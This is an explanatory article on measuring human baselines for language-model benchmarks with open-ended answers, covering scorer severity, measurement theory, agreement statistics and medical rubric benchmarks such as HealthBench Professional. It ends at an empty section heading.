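# Human baselines for language models on open-ended tasks: expert-written answers and independent scoring

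## What a human baseline for open-ended answers is

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the tasks that researchers give to an AI model. It helps readers judge whether the model's score is high or low. For language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the tasks usually come from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring the answers. Some of these tasks, such as writing a letter, a summary or a business recommendation, are open-ended, meaning that many different texts could be good answers.

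A model's score on open-ended tasks is hard to interpret without a human baseline, the score people get on the same tasks. On POLLUX, the Russian-language benchmark from Martynov, Mordasheva and colleagues' *Eye of Judgement* (2025), human experts averaged 1.553 out of 2 and the best model 1.542, so a model averaging 1.5 is roughly at expert level. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people with PhDs or equivalent experience scored only 38% on open-ended biology questions and 48% on chemistry ones, so a model scoring 50% would be ahead of the experts. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) found a comparison with a human baseline in only 32.4% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed.

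A human baseline is fairly simple to measure when each question has one correct answer, because people can take the test and anyone with the answer key can mark it. For *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), a benchmark of questions that people find easy, four people answered each of 315 draft questions with pen and paper or a plain scratchpad, and a reviewer checked their answers against the key. The researchers kept 136 questions, on which 90.8% of individual answers were right. They had dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people solved, so the figure could not have been below 75%. The reviewer traced all 50 wrong answers on these questions to mistakes by the people answering rather than to ambiguous wording.

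An open-ended task, such as writing a letter, has no answer key. One person writes the answer and another judges it, so the human score depends on both the writer's skill and the scorer's strictness. A baseline of 1.5 could come from excellent writers and strict scorers or from ordinary writers and lenient ones, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

### Three uses of an expert's answer

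Researchers use expert-written answers in one of three ways, and only two of these measure how well people perform. In a hypothetical task, a consumer-rights adviser and a language model each write a letter of complaint to a shop that refuses to repair a washing machine that broke down fourteen months after the sale.

Scorers can mark the adviser's letter the same way they mark the model's. Suppose two scorers each give 0, 1 or 2 for accuracy, for a clear demand and for tone. The adviser's six marks add up to 10, an average of 1.67, and the model's add up to 9, an average of 1.5. The adviser's 1.67 is a human baseline, though it is based on only one writer and one task. Letters from later models can be compared with it if their scorers are about as strict.

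The scorers can instead read the two letters side by side, without knowing who wrote which, and pick the better one or call a tie. Over many tasks this produces a win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the scorers judge the model's work better than or equal to the human's. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), which takes the method from *GDPval* (2025), a benchmark of professional work, codes each win or tie as 1 and each loss as 0 and reports the share of 1s. Counting ties this way can make a model look equal to the humans when it loses more often than it wins. For example, a model with 30 wins, 20 ties and 50 losses has a win-or-tie rate of 50%. The rate also only compares the adviser with this particular model, so both letters could be poor.

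A grader can also receive the adviser's letter as a reference answer and grade the model's letter against it. Nobody grades the adviser's letter, which is assumed to be good. If the model cites a relevant law that the adviser forgot, the grader may mark it down for the difference. The score measures how close the model's letter is to one expert's text, so the study doesn't measure human performance, however many experts it paid to write. Under the grading prompt in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), for example, the grader chooses which of two candidate answers comes closer to the quality and content of the reference. The reference is never a candidate, so the grading doesn't compare the model with people.

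The same human-written answer can work well as a reference for graders but badly as an answer to compare against directly. *HREF* (2024) tested language models as graders and found that they agreed with human judges more often when the reference answer was written by a person than when it was written by GPT-4-Turbo. Having the same graders compare a model's answer directly with the human one was much less effective. The paper's explanation is that people may care about correctness and the style of human writing, while the grading models overlook both.

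In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) used expert answers in all three ways. They collected 413 questions about European business decisions from 47 professionals and, for 33 of them, asked the professional who wrote the question for an ideal answer. Two other experts then scored that answer blind, alongside answers from six models. They marked each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities and against a checklist specific to the question. An answer "solved" its question if its average mark was at least 3 and it met at least 60% of the checklist. The experts' answers solved 92.4% of their questions, and the best model, Fable 5, solved 56.9%. The scorers also ranked all the answers by preference, and put the expert's first 74% of the time. Finally, the researchers used 32 expert answers as references for ROUGE and BLEU, two older formulas that count words and phrases shared with a reference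 text. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 scored the same on both formulas, although human scorers had given them clearly different average marks, 3.78 and 3.30.

The size of the 35-point gap between experts and the best model is uncertain for three reasons. The experts' score covers 33 questions, while the model's covers all 413. The people who wrote the ideal answers had also written the checklists, so a high score, 94.9% of the items, was to be expected. Each question was also rewritten, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model met no more than 60% of its checklist, and no such filter was applied to humans. The preference ranking depends less on the checklist and also favors the experts, so their answers were probably better.

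### Writers, scorers and rubrics

A baseline's writers are the people who produce its answers, and its scorers are the people who judge answers, whether from humans or models. Papers do not always make this distinction clear. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), which tests literary and linguistic analysis, reports "human scores" for 17 models on 236 questions. These are marks that people gave to the models. No human answered the questions for comparison, so the scores are not a human baseline, though a reader could easily mistake them for one.

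The same person can write and score answers under separate scoring, a design in which nobody scores an answer they wrote. For *OpenScholar* (2024), a system that answers questions from the scientific literature, 16 experts judged answers, and 12 of them had also written some. The researchers met the requirement by dividing the work so that nobody judged answers to their own questions.

A criterion is one aspect of quality that scorers mark separately, such as accuracy or tone. A rubric is the set of written rules for marking answers. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts rubrics by how finely they divide quality. Scorers using a holistic rubric would give the letter of complaint one overall mark. With an analytic rubric, they would give separate marks for accuracy, demand and tone. With an atomic rubric, they would answer yes-or-no questions,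 such as whether the letter gives the date of purchase.

How quality is divided into criteria affects how well scorers agree. In EuroExec, the correlation between two experts' marks for the same answer was 0.29 on the five broad qualities and 0.52 on the checklist, where 1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 none. Some of the disagreement arises because some scorers mark more harshly than others. Researchers usually address this by having several scorers judge the same answer on the same criterion and averaging their marks. EuroExec used two scorers per answer, and POLLUX used two to five, depending on the criterion. With correlations as low as 0.29, any single answer's mark still depends a good deal on luck when only two scorers judge it.

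Blinding means hiding from the scorers whether a person or a model wrote an answer. Traces of style are harder to remove than names, and the experts in *GDPval* may have recognised some models by their em dashes or first-person phrasing.

Because expert scorers are slow and expensive (EuroExec took more than 4,000 hours of their time), many studies instead use an automated grader, a language model that scores or compares answers. Automated graders can shrink or widen the differences that human scorers find between models. LALA compared two base models, which have had only their initial training, with further-trained versions of the same models. The gaps were 32.4 and 37.8 percentage points when people scored the answers, but 20.4 and 26.6 with an automated grader. In EuroExec, the automated grader widened the differences. Human marks for the six models ranged from 3.04 to 4.14, while the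 automated marks ranged from 2.72 to 4.54. The same scorers therefore have to mark both the human baseline and the model answers, because human and automated marks aren't comparable even when they use the same rubric.

### The choices behind the number

Building a human baseline requires choosing who writes the answers. "Expert" is a broad term, and the loosest baselines use whoever is available. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) advises choosing people with the level of expertise that the comparison calls for and excluding members of the research team. *SciPredict* (2026), a benchmark on predicting experimental results, recruited scientists who had not helped build it and matched their fields to the questions; 74.4% of them had doctorates. The research group Epoch AI was stricter still about prior exposure to the material. When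 it ran a human competition on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, it excluded one problem because the person who wrote it turned out to be a contestant. EuroExec, by contrast, had question writers answer their own questions.

A human baseline also depends on how much time people had and which tools they could use. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes teams that had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could search the internet and write code but not use generative AI. It says people would quite possibly have done much better with more time. Few studies are this explicit. *HumanVQA* (2026), an audit of benchmarks that pair images with questions, found 49 with a human baseline, only one of which stated a time limit. Omitting the time limit is a bigger problem for written work, because in fifteen minutes an adviser can write only a draft, not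 the answer she would send after an afternoon's work. The rule on AI tools matters just as much. If writers may consult a chatbot, the baseline measures people working with a model, which may be worth measuring but should not be called a human baseline.

Pay is easy to overlook, but it may affect human scores. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) reviewed the studies behind a well-known set of language-understanding tests and found hourly rates from $3.60 to $23.75, with some not stated. They suspect that the lowest rates reduced human scores, which is plausible, but they did not test it. Epoch AI gave the winning teams prizes of up to $1,000 and paid every other contestant $150.

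A description of a human baseline also covers how many scorers there were, how qualified they were, whether they also wrote answers, and whether they knew whose answers they were scoring. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) ask for these details as well as details about the people tested. A report that follows the standard describes who the scorers were, how they worked and how far they agreed. It also describes how the researchers recruited and motivated the people in the baseline, and how the human test differed from the model's.

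### Average, best and pooled performance

Even with all of that settled, the same human answers can yield several baselines. Suppose three advisers each write two letters, one about the washing machine and one about a cancelled flight. Each mark below is already an average over scorers and criteria.

| | Washing machine | Cancelled flight | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser A | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
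| Adviser B | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Adviser C | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Highest mark for each letter | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

The average adviser scores 1.3 and the best adviser scores 1.5. The pooled figure, which takes the strongest letter on each task no matter who wrote it, is 1.7. A model that averages 1.5 therefore beats the average adviser, equals the best one and falls below the pooled figure, so whether it beats "the experts" depends on which baseline is used. The pooled figure is always at least as high as the best adviser's score, because no adviser can exceed the highest mark on any task. Adding writers can raise the pooled figure but can't lower it.

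Epoch AI's competition shows how much a human baseline can vary. Eight teams of four or five people each solved between 13% and 26% of the problems, with an average of 19%, and 35% of the problems were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini, a strong model in 2025, solved 22%, more than the average team but less than the best team or all the teams combined. Epoch AI considers the 35% somewhat too generous to humans, because it allows them up to eight attempts at each problem while the model had one. It considers the 19% somewhat too harsh, because no team had a specialist in every field the problems covered.

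Older benchmarks mixed these kinds of human score. For most of its tasks, *SuperGLUE* (2019), a set of language tests, reported a pooled figure, the majority vote of five crowd workers. Declerck and colleagues found that the "human" score for another task in the set was an average over individuals, and that the score for a separate reading test came from one arbitrarily chosen worker. They contrast this with chess, where IBM's computer Deep Blue had to play Garry Kasparov rather than an average club member. Averages also hide how much people differ. In *From Polyester Girlfriends to Blind Mice* (2025), a Slovene test of implied meaning, people answered about 85% of the questions correctly, but on one type of question the standard deviation between individuals reached 16 percentage points.

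Researchers cannot pool letters by majority vote, because five letters cannot be tallied into a single answer. To get a pooled figure, they can take the highest-marked letter for each task, as in the table, but this partly selects for lucky marks, which could raise the figure considerably when scorers agree as loosely as EuroExec's. Having one group of scorers choose the strongest letter and another group mark it afresh would remove most of that effect. Alternatively, a panel can write a single letter together. The joint letter may be better than any its members would have written alone, or writing by committee may make it worse.

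## What measurement theory says about separate scoring groups

Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities with tests, have long had to allow for strict and lenient scorers in essay exams. They treat a criterion score, which is one scorer's mark for one answer on one criterion, as a sum of parts:

criterion score = overall mean + answer quality − criterion difficulty − scorer severity + interactions + error

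Difficulty and severity have minus signs because a harder criterion or a stricter scorer lowers the mark.

### The parts of a score

Suppose criterion scores in a study average 1.4 out of 2. The adviser's letter about the washing machine is 0.3 better than the average answer, accuracy is 0.1 harder than the average criterion, and the scorer is 0.2 stricter than the average scorer. Together these give 1.4 + 0.3 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 1.4. The scorer can only give 0, 1 or 2, so the actual mark will be a little above or below 1.4. Interactions and error account for the difference.

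A human baseline is meant to measure answer quality, but criterion difficulty can have a much larger effect on scores. Experts marking models' answers on POLLUX gave an average of 1.99 for avoiding excessive repetition and 0.57 for literacy. Two sets of equally good answers would therefore get different averages if scorers marked one set on more of the hard criteria. Scorer severity is a person's tendency to give lower marks than others for work of the same quality, whatever they are marking.

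Interactions are effects that appear only in certain combinations, as when a letter is strong on accuracy but weak on tone, or a scorer is strict about law but relaxed about style. For a human baseline, the most important interaction is between the scorer and the source of the answer. One scorer may dislike the headings and bullet points that chatbots often use and mark every model down for them, while another finds them helpful.

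Error is whatever remains, such as the difference between the marks a scorer would give the same letter on Monday and on Friday. To separate error from the interactions, the same scorer has to mark some answers more than once. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, had automated graders mark every answer three times for this reason.

### Two meanings of "non-overlapping"

Martynov and colleagues write that panel experts wrote POLLUX's human answers and that "non-overlapping expert groups" scored them. This could mean that nobody scored their own answers, or that one group scored the human answers and a different group scored the models'. These two arrangements affect the result very differently.

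Keeping writers from scoring their own answers removes any bias they have toward their own work. Suppose three advisers each write a letter, all three mark every letter, and each gives their own letter 0.2 more than it deserves. Every letter then has one inflated mark out of three, which raises the human average by about 0.07. The model's average doesn't change, because no scorer wrote its answers.

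Scorers can still differ in strictness. If each of three advisers marks only the other two letters, a strict adviser has a small advantage because her own letter is the only one she doesn't mark. If she is 0.3 points stricter than her colleagues and the three letters are equally good, her letter's average score will be 0.15 points higher than theirs.

A bigger problem arises when different groups score the human and model answers, because the gap between the two averages is then the difference in quality minus the difference in severity. The marks alone can't separate quality from severity. POLLUX's experts led the best model by 0.011. If the group marking the experts was 0.1 more lenient than the group marking the model, the model's answers were actually 0.089 better. If it was 0.1 stricter, the experts' lead was actually 0.111. One group would only have to give one point less on one mark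 in ten to create that 0.1 difference in severity.

The phrase in the POLLUX appendix fits either arrangement, so readers can't rule out a severity gap. Resnick, Kong and colleagues (2021) avoid this ambiguity in *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* by giving the two groups different names. The software is compared with a "benchmark panel" of people, and an "evaluation panel" judges both. Their work concerns tasks where people sort items into categories, such as deciding whether a comment breaks a site's rules.

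### Making scores from different groups comparable

The simplest remedy is for every scorer to mark both human and model answers to the same tasks. A strict scorer then takes the same amount off both, so her severity doesn't affect the difference between their scores. The answers also need to be in mixed order. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, notes that severity can drift over time and needs monitoring. If scorers marked all the models' answers in spring and the human ones in autumn, they might have become stricter in between.

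Having every scorer mark every answer often takes too much time. In POLLUX, for example, experts spent 24,447 hours scoring the models' answers. When groups have to mark different answers, researchers can also give them some answers in common. Suppose two groups mark the same 20 answers, and their average marks are 1.50 and 1.40. The second group is about 0.1 stricter, so the researchers add 0.1 to its marks on the other answers.

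The correction is uncertain. If the gap between the two groups' marks varies from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 0.3, estimating the average gap from 20 shared answers gives a standard error of 0.067, which is six times POLLUX's lead. Reducing the standard error to half the lead would take almost 3,000 shared answers. The shared set also needs both human and model answers, because a group may be strict with one kind and lenient with the other. Severity measured on one task may not carry over to another. *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge* (2025) compared human scorers, a language model and an older machine-learning system on two tasks and found much larger differences in severity on the second.

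Another remedy is to mix human and model answers together and assign them to scorers at random, so that strict and lenient scorers each get some of both. Randomly dividing the scorers into one group for human answers and another for model answers works less well. With ten scorers in each group and a standard deviation of 0.15 in individual severity, chance alone would still typically make the groups' average severity differ by about 0.07.

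### Generalizability theory

Generalizability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, estimates how much each part of the sum contributes to the variation in marks. Once researchers know these contributions, they can calculate how much precision they would gain from more scorers or more answers. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) applies the theory to human and LLM scorers of a Chinese exam and contrasts it with classical test theory, which treats all error as one quantity.

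*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on LLM scoring, explains the theory's distinction between relative and absolute error. Relative error includes only what can change the order of the answers. Absolute error also includes whatever moves all the scores up or down, such as how severe the scorers are. Relative error is enough when the same scorers mark the human and model answers. Absolute error, which is larger, applies when new scorers mark next year's model and researchers compare its scores with this year's human average.

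In Anand's study, nine automated graders marked answers from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompts) on several benchmarks. Some graders favored particular systems, and this interaction doesn't average out over more questions, because each grader favors the same systems on every question. Anand measured reliability on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.8 is the usual target. On MT-Bench, a set of conversation tasks, the reliability of a single grader could reach at most 0.60 with unlimited questions, or 0.798 when Anand counted only the six current-generation graders.

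The same arithmetic applies to human scorers, though their preferences may be stronger or weaker. Suppose their preferences for or against each source have a standard deviation of 0.1 across scorers. Even with unlimited answers, the study could not reliably detect a difference smaller than 1.96 × √(2 × 0.1² ÷ 10), or about 0.09, with ten scorers. Detecting a lead of 0.011 would take about 635 scorers.

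Changing the grading format may help more than hiring hundreds of people. When Anand's graders chose between two answers instead of giving marks, the most a single grader could reach rose to 0.986. But a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first than when it came second, so comparisons need to use both orders.

### Many-facet Rasch models

A simple sum works imperfectly when the only marks are 0, 1 and 2. An excellent letter may get a 2 from strict and lenient scorers alike, so their difference in severity doesn't show. The many-facet Rasch model, which John Michael Linacre introduced in 1989, therefore applies the sum to the odds of getting the higher of two neighboring marks. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, use this form:

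log(probability of mark k ÷ probability of mark k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold for k

The threshold measures how hard it is to move up to that mark. For example, a letter might have quality 1.0, with a criterion difficulty of 0.2 and a threshold of 0 for a mark of 2. For a scorer with severity 0.3, the sum is 0.5, which gives a 62% chance of a 2 when the choice is between 1 and 2. For a lenient scorer with severity −0.3, the sum is 1.1 and the chance is 75%.

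Sachdeva and Boudol used the model to compare language models with people as raters of hate speech. They took 70 social media comments with more than 200 human ratings each and fixed the comments' scores and the questions' difficulties at the values from the human ratings. The shared comments linked the two groups of raters, so each language model's severity could be estimated on the human scale. Across 33 models, the more capable ones tended to have a higher threshold for calling a comment hateful (a correlation of 0.52), so a severity correction for one automated grader may be wrong for its successor.

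Other researchers have applied the approach to marks given by people. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, propose using models of this family to correct human judgments of AI output. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026), which studies essays by language learners, converts the estimates back into ordinary marks. Each essay gets a "fair average", the mark a scorer of average severity would be expected to give it. A human baseline reported as fair averages would be easier to read than one in log-odds.

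The standard model also makes assumptions that real scorers may break. *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out that common versions assume a scorer is equally severe with everyone they mark, regardless of the order of marking. Scorers can also differ in ways other than severity. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) lists centrality, the habit of giving mostly middle marks, which would make good and bad answers look more alike. And if two scoring groups have no scorers or answers in common, the model can't separate the scorers' severity from the quality of the answers unless researchers add an assumption, such as that the groups are equally severe on average.

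### Why 7,537 scores are not 7,537 observations

POLLUX's human baseline is based on 7,537 criterion scores from only 140 answers, or about 54 scores per answer. Scores for the same answer tend to be similar, because a good answer gets high marks from most scorers on most criteria, so the 54th score adds much less information than the first.

A standard formula from survey statistics estimates how many independent scores would be equally informative:

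effective number = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of scores, m is the number of scores per answer, and ρ is the correlation between scores for the same answer. Martynov and colleagues don't give ρ in their description of the baseline, so the values below are illustrative.

| Correlation between scores for the same answer | Effective number of scores |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7,537 |
| 0.1 | about 1,200 |
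| 0.3 | about 450 |
| 1 | 140 |

More scores per answer barely help. At a correlation of 0.1, doubling the scores on each of the 140 answers would raise the effective number of scores from about 1,200 to 1,290, while doubling the number of answers would raise it to about 2,400.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found a similar effect in ordinary benchmarks, where several questions often concern the same passage. Accounting for this clustering tripled the standard error on the reading test DROP, equivalent to losing about eight-ninths of the questions. On RACE-H, another reading test, the standard error grew by only 10%.

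For POLLUX, the correction makes an already uncertain lead more uncertain. If individual scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6, 7,537 independent scores would give a margin of error of 0.014 on the human average, which is more than the 0.011 lead. With 1,200 effective scores the margin is 0.034, and with 450 it is 0.055. The uncertainty in the model's average adds to these margins.

The number of writers limits the evidence too. The POLLUX appendix doesn't give the number of people who wrote the 140 answers. If ten people wrote them, each would account for about 754 scores. Even a correlation of 0.05 between scores for the same writer would reduce the effective number of scores to about 195. Even if the scores described these ten writers well, they might provide little evidence about experts in general.

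The choice of tasks raises the same issue. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a benchmark's own questions from performance on the wider set of similar questions. Performance on the wider set is harder to estimate, and NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the benchmark's questions but not on the wider set. POLLUX's result also changes with the tasks included. In one of its tables, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scores 1.569 against the experts' 1.553 because the model's average there covers only some of the tasks.

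### Agreement and chance

Researchers often report agreement between scorers as evidence that the marks are reliable. POLLUX uses "verdict confidence", the share of scorers who gave the most common mark. If five scorers give 0, 1, 2, 2 and 2, verdict confidence is 0.6. Martynov and colleagues chose this measure because they found the usual statistics harder to interpret. It averaged 0.888 for experts marking models' answers, which they call extremely high agreement.

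Verdict confidence is well above zero, however, even when scorers mark at random. Suppose three scorers each pick 0, 1 or 2, with each mark equally likely. Of the 27 possible combinations, all three scorers agree in 3, exactly two agree in 18, and none agree in 6. Verdict confidence is 1, 2/3 and 1/3 in these cases, so its average over all 27 combinations is 17/27, or 0.63. With two random scorers, it is 1 a third of the time and 1/2 otherwise, for an average of 0.67. Even if two scorers never agree, it is 0.5.

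Correcting for chance measures how much of the possible improvement over guessing the scorers achieved. The usual formula, used in statistics such as Cohen's kappa, is (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance). Applied to POLLUX's verdict confidence of 0.888, it gives 0.70 with three scorers and 0.66 with two, which is still substantial agreement. On creativity, which two scorers normally marked, verdict confidence was 0.764. The two scorers gave the same mark only about 53% of the time, and the corrected figure is 0.29.

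Even after this correction, the measure overstates agreement when one mark is much more common than the others. Nearly every answer got a 2 for avoiding excessive repetition, and verdict confidence on that criterion was 0.989. Three scorers who gave a 2 to 99% of answers without reading them would get about the same result. Including many such criteria in an average makes agreement look higher than it is on the difficult ones. Verdict confidence also ignores the size of disagreements, so a split between 0 and 2 counts the same as one between 1 and 2.

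High agreement doesn't show that the marks are right, either. In Sachdeva and Boudol's study, language models agreed well on whether comments called for violence, scoring 0.758 on Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure. But the thresholds between the possible answers were out of order, a sign that the rating scale wasn't working properly. Similarly, two groups of human scorers could each have almost perfect internal agreement even if one group marked 0.1 lower than the other.

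### Testing for a difference and for equivalence

To test whether experts or a model wrote better answers, researchers can first subtract the model's score from the human score on each task. Miller recommends this paired approach because some tasks are hard for everyone, and subtracting removes much of that variation. The researchers then average the differences and calculate a 95% confidence interval, clustering the tasks if the same person wrote several answers. An interval that excludes zero is evidence of a difference. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, provides paired and clustered comparisons.

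POLLUX's published averages allow a rough version of this test. They cover 25 types of task that both the experts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted. The experts' average lead is 0.016, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.09, so the data don't show who was better. Claude scored higher on 15 of the 25 types. The experts' lead depends on one type, problem-solving activities, where they scored 1.701 and Claude scored 1.070. Without it, Claude leads by 0.009.

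A study with very few answers would rarely find a difference between experts and models, so failing to find one doesn't show that they are equally good. To show equivalence, researchers first set lower and upper limits for a difference too small to matter. They then run two tests, one for whether the true difference is above the lower limit and one for whether it is below the upper limit. They can do this by checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the limits. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% chance of error.

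For the 25 POLLUX task types, the 90% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.08. This result would pass an equivalence test with limits of ±0.1 but fail one with limits of ±0.05. Researchers therefore need to set the limits before they see the results, so that they can't choose limits the data happen to meet. A claim that a model is at least nearly as good as experts needs only one of the two tests, because it doesn't matter if the model is much better.

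Neither test corrects for severity. If different groups marked the experts' answers and the model's, and the group marking the experts' answers was 0.1 more lenient, the 90% interval would move to between −0.15 and −0.02. The model would then be ahead, and the result would no longer pass with limits of ±0.1.

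## Expert baselines scored with professional rubrics in medicine and science

POLLUX's experts scored general qualities such as literacy and creativity. In medicine and science, the quality of an answer depends more on particular facts, so researchers often have specialists write a separate rubric for each task.

Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient with weak kidneys can take a certain antibiotic. A rubric for this question might give 5 points for halving the dose, 3 for repeating the kidney test within a few days and 2 for naming a side effect to watch for. It might subtract 6 points for recommending the full dose. A reply that says only "yes, at half the dose" contains no mistake but earns 5 of the 10 available points, or 50%.

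### HealthBench Professional

OpenAI released HealthBench Professional in April 2026, alongside a version of ChatGPT for clinicians. The benchmark has 525 cases, each with its own rubric developed by physicians. A case is a conversation between a clinician and a chatbot, and the task is to write the chatbot's next reply. The conversations cover consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research.

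Physicians with unlimited time and internet access wrote the human baseline replies, which scored 43.7 out of 100, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*. GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, which can search the medical literature. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro 43.8 and Grok 4.20 36.1. The 59.0 may be the fairer comparison because the physicians could look things up too, but it also reflects whatever else OpenAI built into the product.

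Some of these differences are too small to interpret. If the gap between a model's score and the physicians' has a standard deviation of 40 points across cases, the average gap over 525 cases has a 95% margin of error of 3.4 points. GPT-5.4's lead of 4.4 points would exceed that margin, but Claude's lead of 3.3 and Gemini's of 0.1 would not. The margin would be wider if a few physicians wrote most of the replies.

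Physicians developed the rubrics, but an automated grader applies them. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent evaluation of medical AI, re-ran the benchmark with the official grader settings, which use GPT-5.4. If OpenAI graded the physicians' replies the same way, the grader's overall strictness affects the physicians' and the models' scores equally. But GPT-5.4 was also one of the models tested. If it gives higher scores to replies that resemble its own, that bias accounts for part of its lead over the physicians.

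Later models have moved further ahead of the physicians. GPT-5.5 scored 51.8. The InclusionMed researchers had each of 22 models answer every case eight times, sorted the cases into five kinds of work, and published the scores of ten leading models on each kind. GPT-6 Astra's lowest score was 61.4, for research and teaching, so its overall score must be at least 17.7 points above the physicians' 43.7. Six of the ten models scored above 43.7 on every kind of work. Qwen3.8 Max may be below the physicians overall, with 34.3 on treatment and 47.9 on diagnosis.

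Independent runs like this one also guard against developer mistakes. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and revised the model's HealthBench values nineteen days later because it had misconfigured the evaluations.

### Adjusting scores for length

A longer reply has more chances to mention something on the rubric. OpenAI therefore ran several of its models at different verbosity settings, estimated how many points the extra length brought, and now adjusts scores accordingly. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), a reply of 2,000 characters, or roughly 300 words, keeps its score. On HealthBench Professional, every 500 characters beyond that cost 1.47 points, and shorter replies gain points at the same rate:

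adjusted score = raw score − 1.47 × (length − 2,000) ÷ 500

| Model | Raw score | Mean length (characters) | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.0 | 3,400 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |

The GPT scores that The Decoder lists match the adjusted column, so the physicians' 43.7 is presumably adjusted too. If so, whether a model beats the physicians can depend on the adjustment. If the physicians' replies averaged 1,000 characters, for example, the adjustment would have added 2.9 points to a raw score of 40.8. GPT-5.1 would then lead them by 7.2 points on raw scores but trail them by 4.1 on adjusted scores.

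A length-adjustment rate estimated from OpenAI's models may not suit people. A physician who writes another 500 characters might add a warning worth several points or a polite closing worth nothing. The rate may not suit other companies' models either. In the InclusionMed run, before any adjustment for length, Claude Opus 5.5 earned 84% of the available weight on completeness criteria and GPT-6 Astra earned 74%. Claude was also slightly ahead on medical accuracy, 77% to 76%. Yet after the adjustment, Astra led on four of the five kinds of work. This is probably partly because Claude lost points for writing longer replies, though Astra also did better on some other criteria, such as communication.

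The value of extra length also depends on the criteria. On the original HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, the penalty for 500 extra characters was 2.99 points. It was only 0.20 on HealthBench Consensus, which keeps only highly validated criteria, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Perhaps longer replies mostly gain points on the less well-validated criteria. If so, a baseline scored only on well-validated criteria would be fairer to experts who write briefly. But models already score about 95 on the Consensus version, so longer replies may have little left to gain.

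### Choosing tasks that models fail

Benchmark builders prefer hard tasks because easy ones don't separate strong models from weak ones. InclusionMed leaves out the original HealthBench because it also separated models poorly. The scores of eight models of very different strength had a standard deviation of 4 points or less.

About a third of the cases in HealthBench Professional came from red teaming, in which doctors looked for weaknesses in the models. OpenAI also included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their usual rate. The Decoder mentions no similar search for cases that physicians find hard.

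Such a selection lowers the models' scores more than the physicians'. In the hypothetical example below, the model finds 20% of ordinary conversations hard, but 70% of those in the benchmark.

| | Share of ordinary conversations | Share of the benchmark | Model's score | Physicians' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for the model | 80% | 30% | 70 | 55 |
| Hard for the model | 20% | 70% | 40 | 45 |

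On ordinary conversations, the model averages 64 and the physicians 53. On the benchmark, the model averages 49 and the physicians 48, so the model's lead falls from 11 points to 1. How much the lead shrinks depends on whether the same conversations are hard for both. If the physicians' score also dropped by 30 points on the hard conversations, the model's lead would stay the same.

When models outscore experts despite this disadvantage, as most did on HealthBench Professional, the selection of tasks makes their lead more convincing. When experts outscore models, it is unclear how much of their lead comes from that selection. EuroExec has this problem because its researchers rewrote questions until a model did badly on them.

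The disadvantage is probably greatest for the models whose failures guided the selection. A new model that is no better overall than an older one would fail on somewhat different cases, so it would tend to score higher on a set built from the older model's failures. This may explain part of the rise from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6 Astra. If the doctors did their red teaming mainly on OpenAI's models, Claude and Gemini also had a small advantage over GPT-5.4.

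OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) also compares physicians with models, using conversations that OpenAI describes as representative. Physicians wrote replies with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. A separate panel of physicians then compared these with models' replies, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. The panel rated GPT-5.5 Instant, a model available to free users, above the physicians on accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and helpfulness for health decisions. In their replies, the physicians more often missed warning signs, ignored the local healthcare system or failed to ask for information they needed.

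This makes it less likely that the models lead on HealthBench Professional only because of bias in GPT-5.4's grading. But OpenAI was still testing its own product, and the announcement doesn't mention blinding. If the panelists could tell which replies came from ChatGPT, their opinions of chatbots may have influenced their ratings.

### Short answers and rubrics that reward coverage

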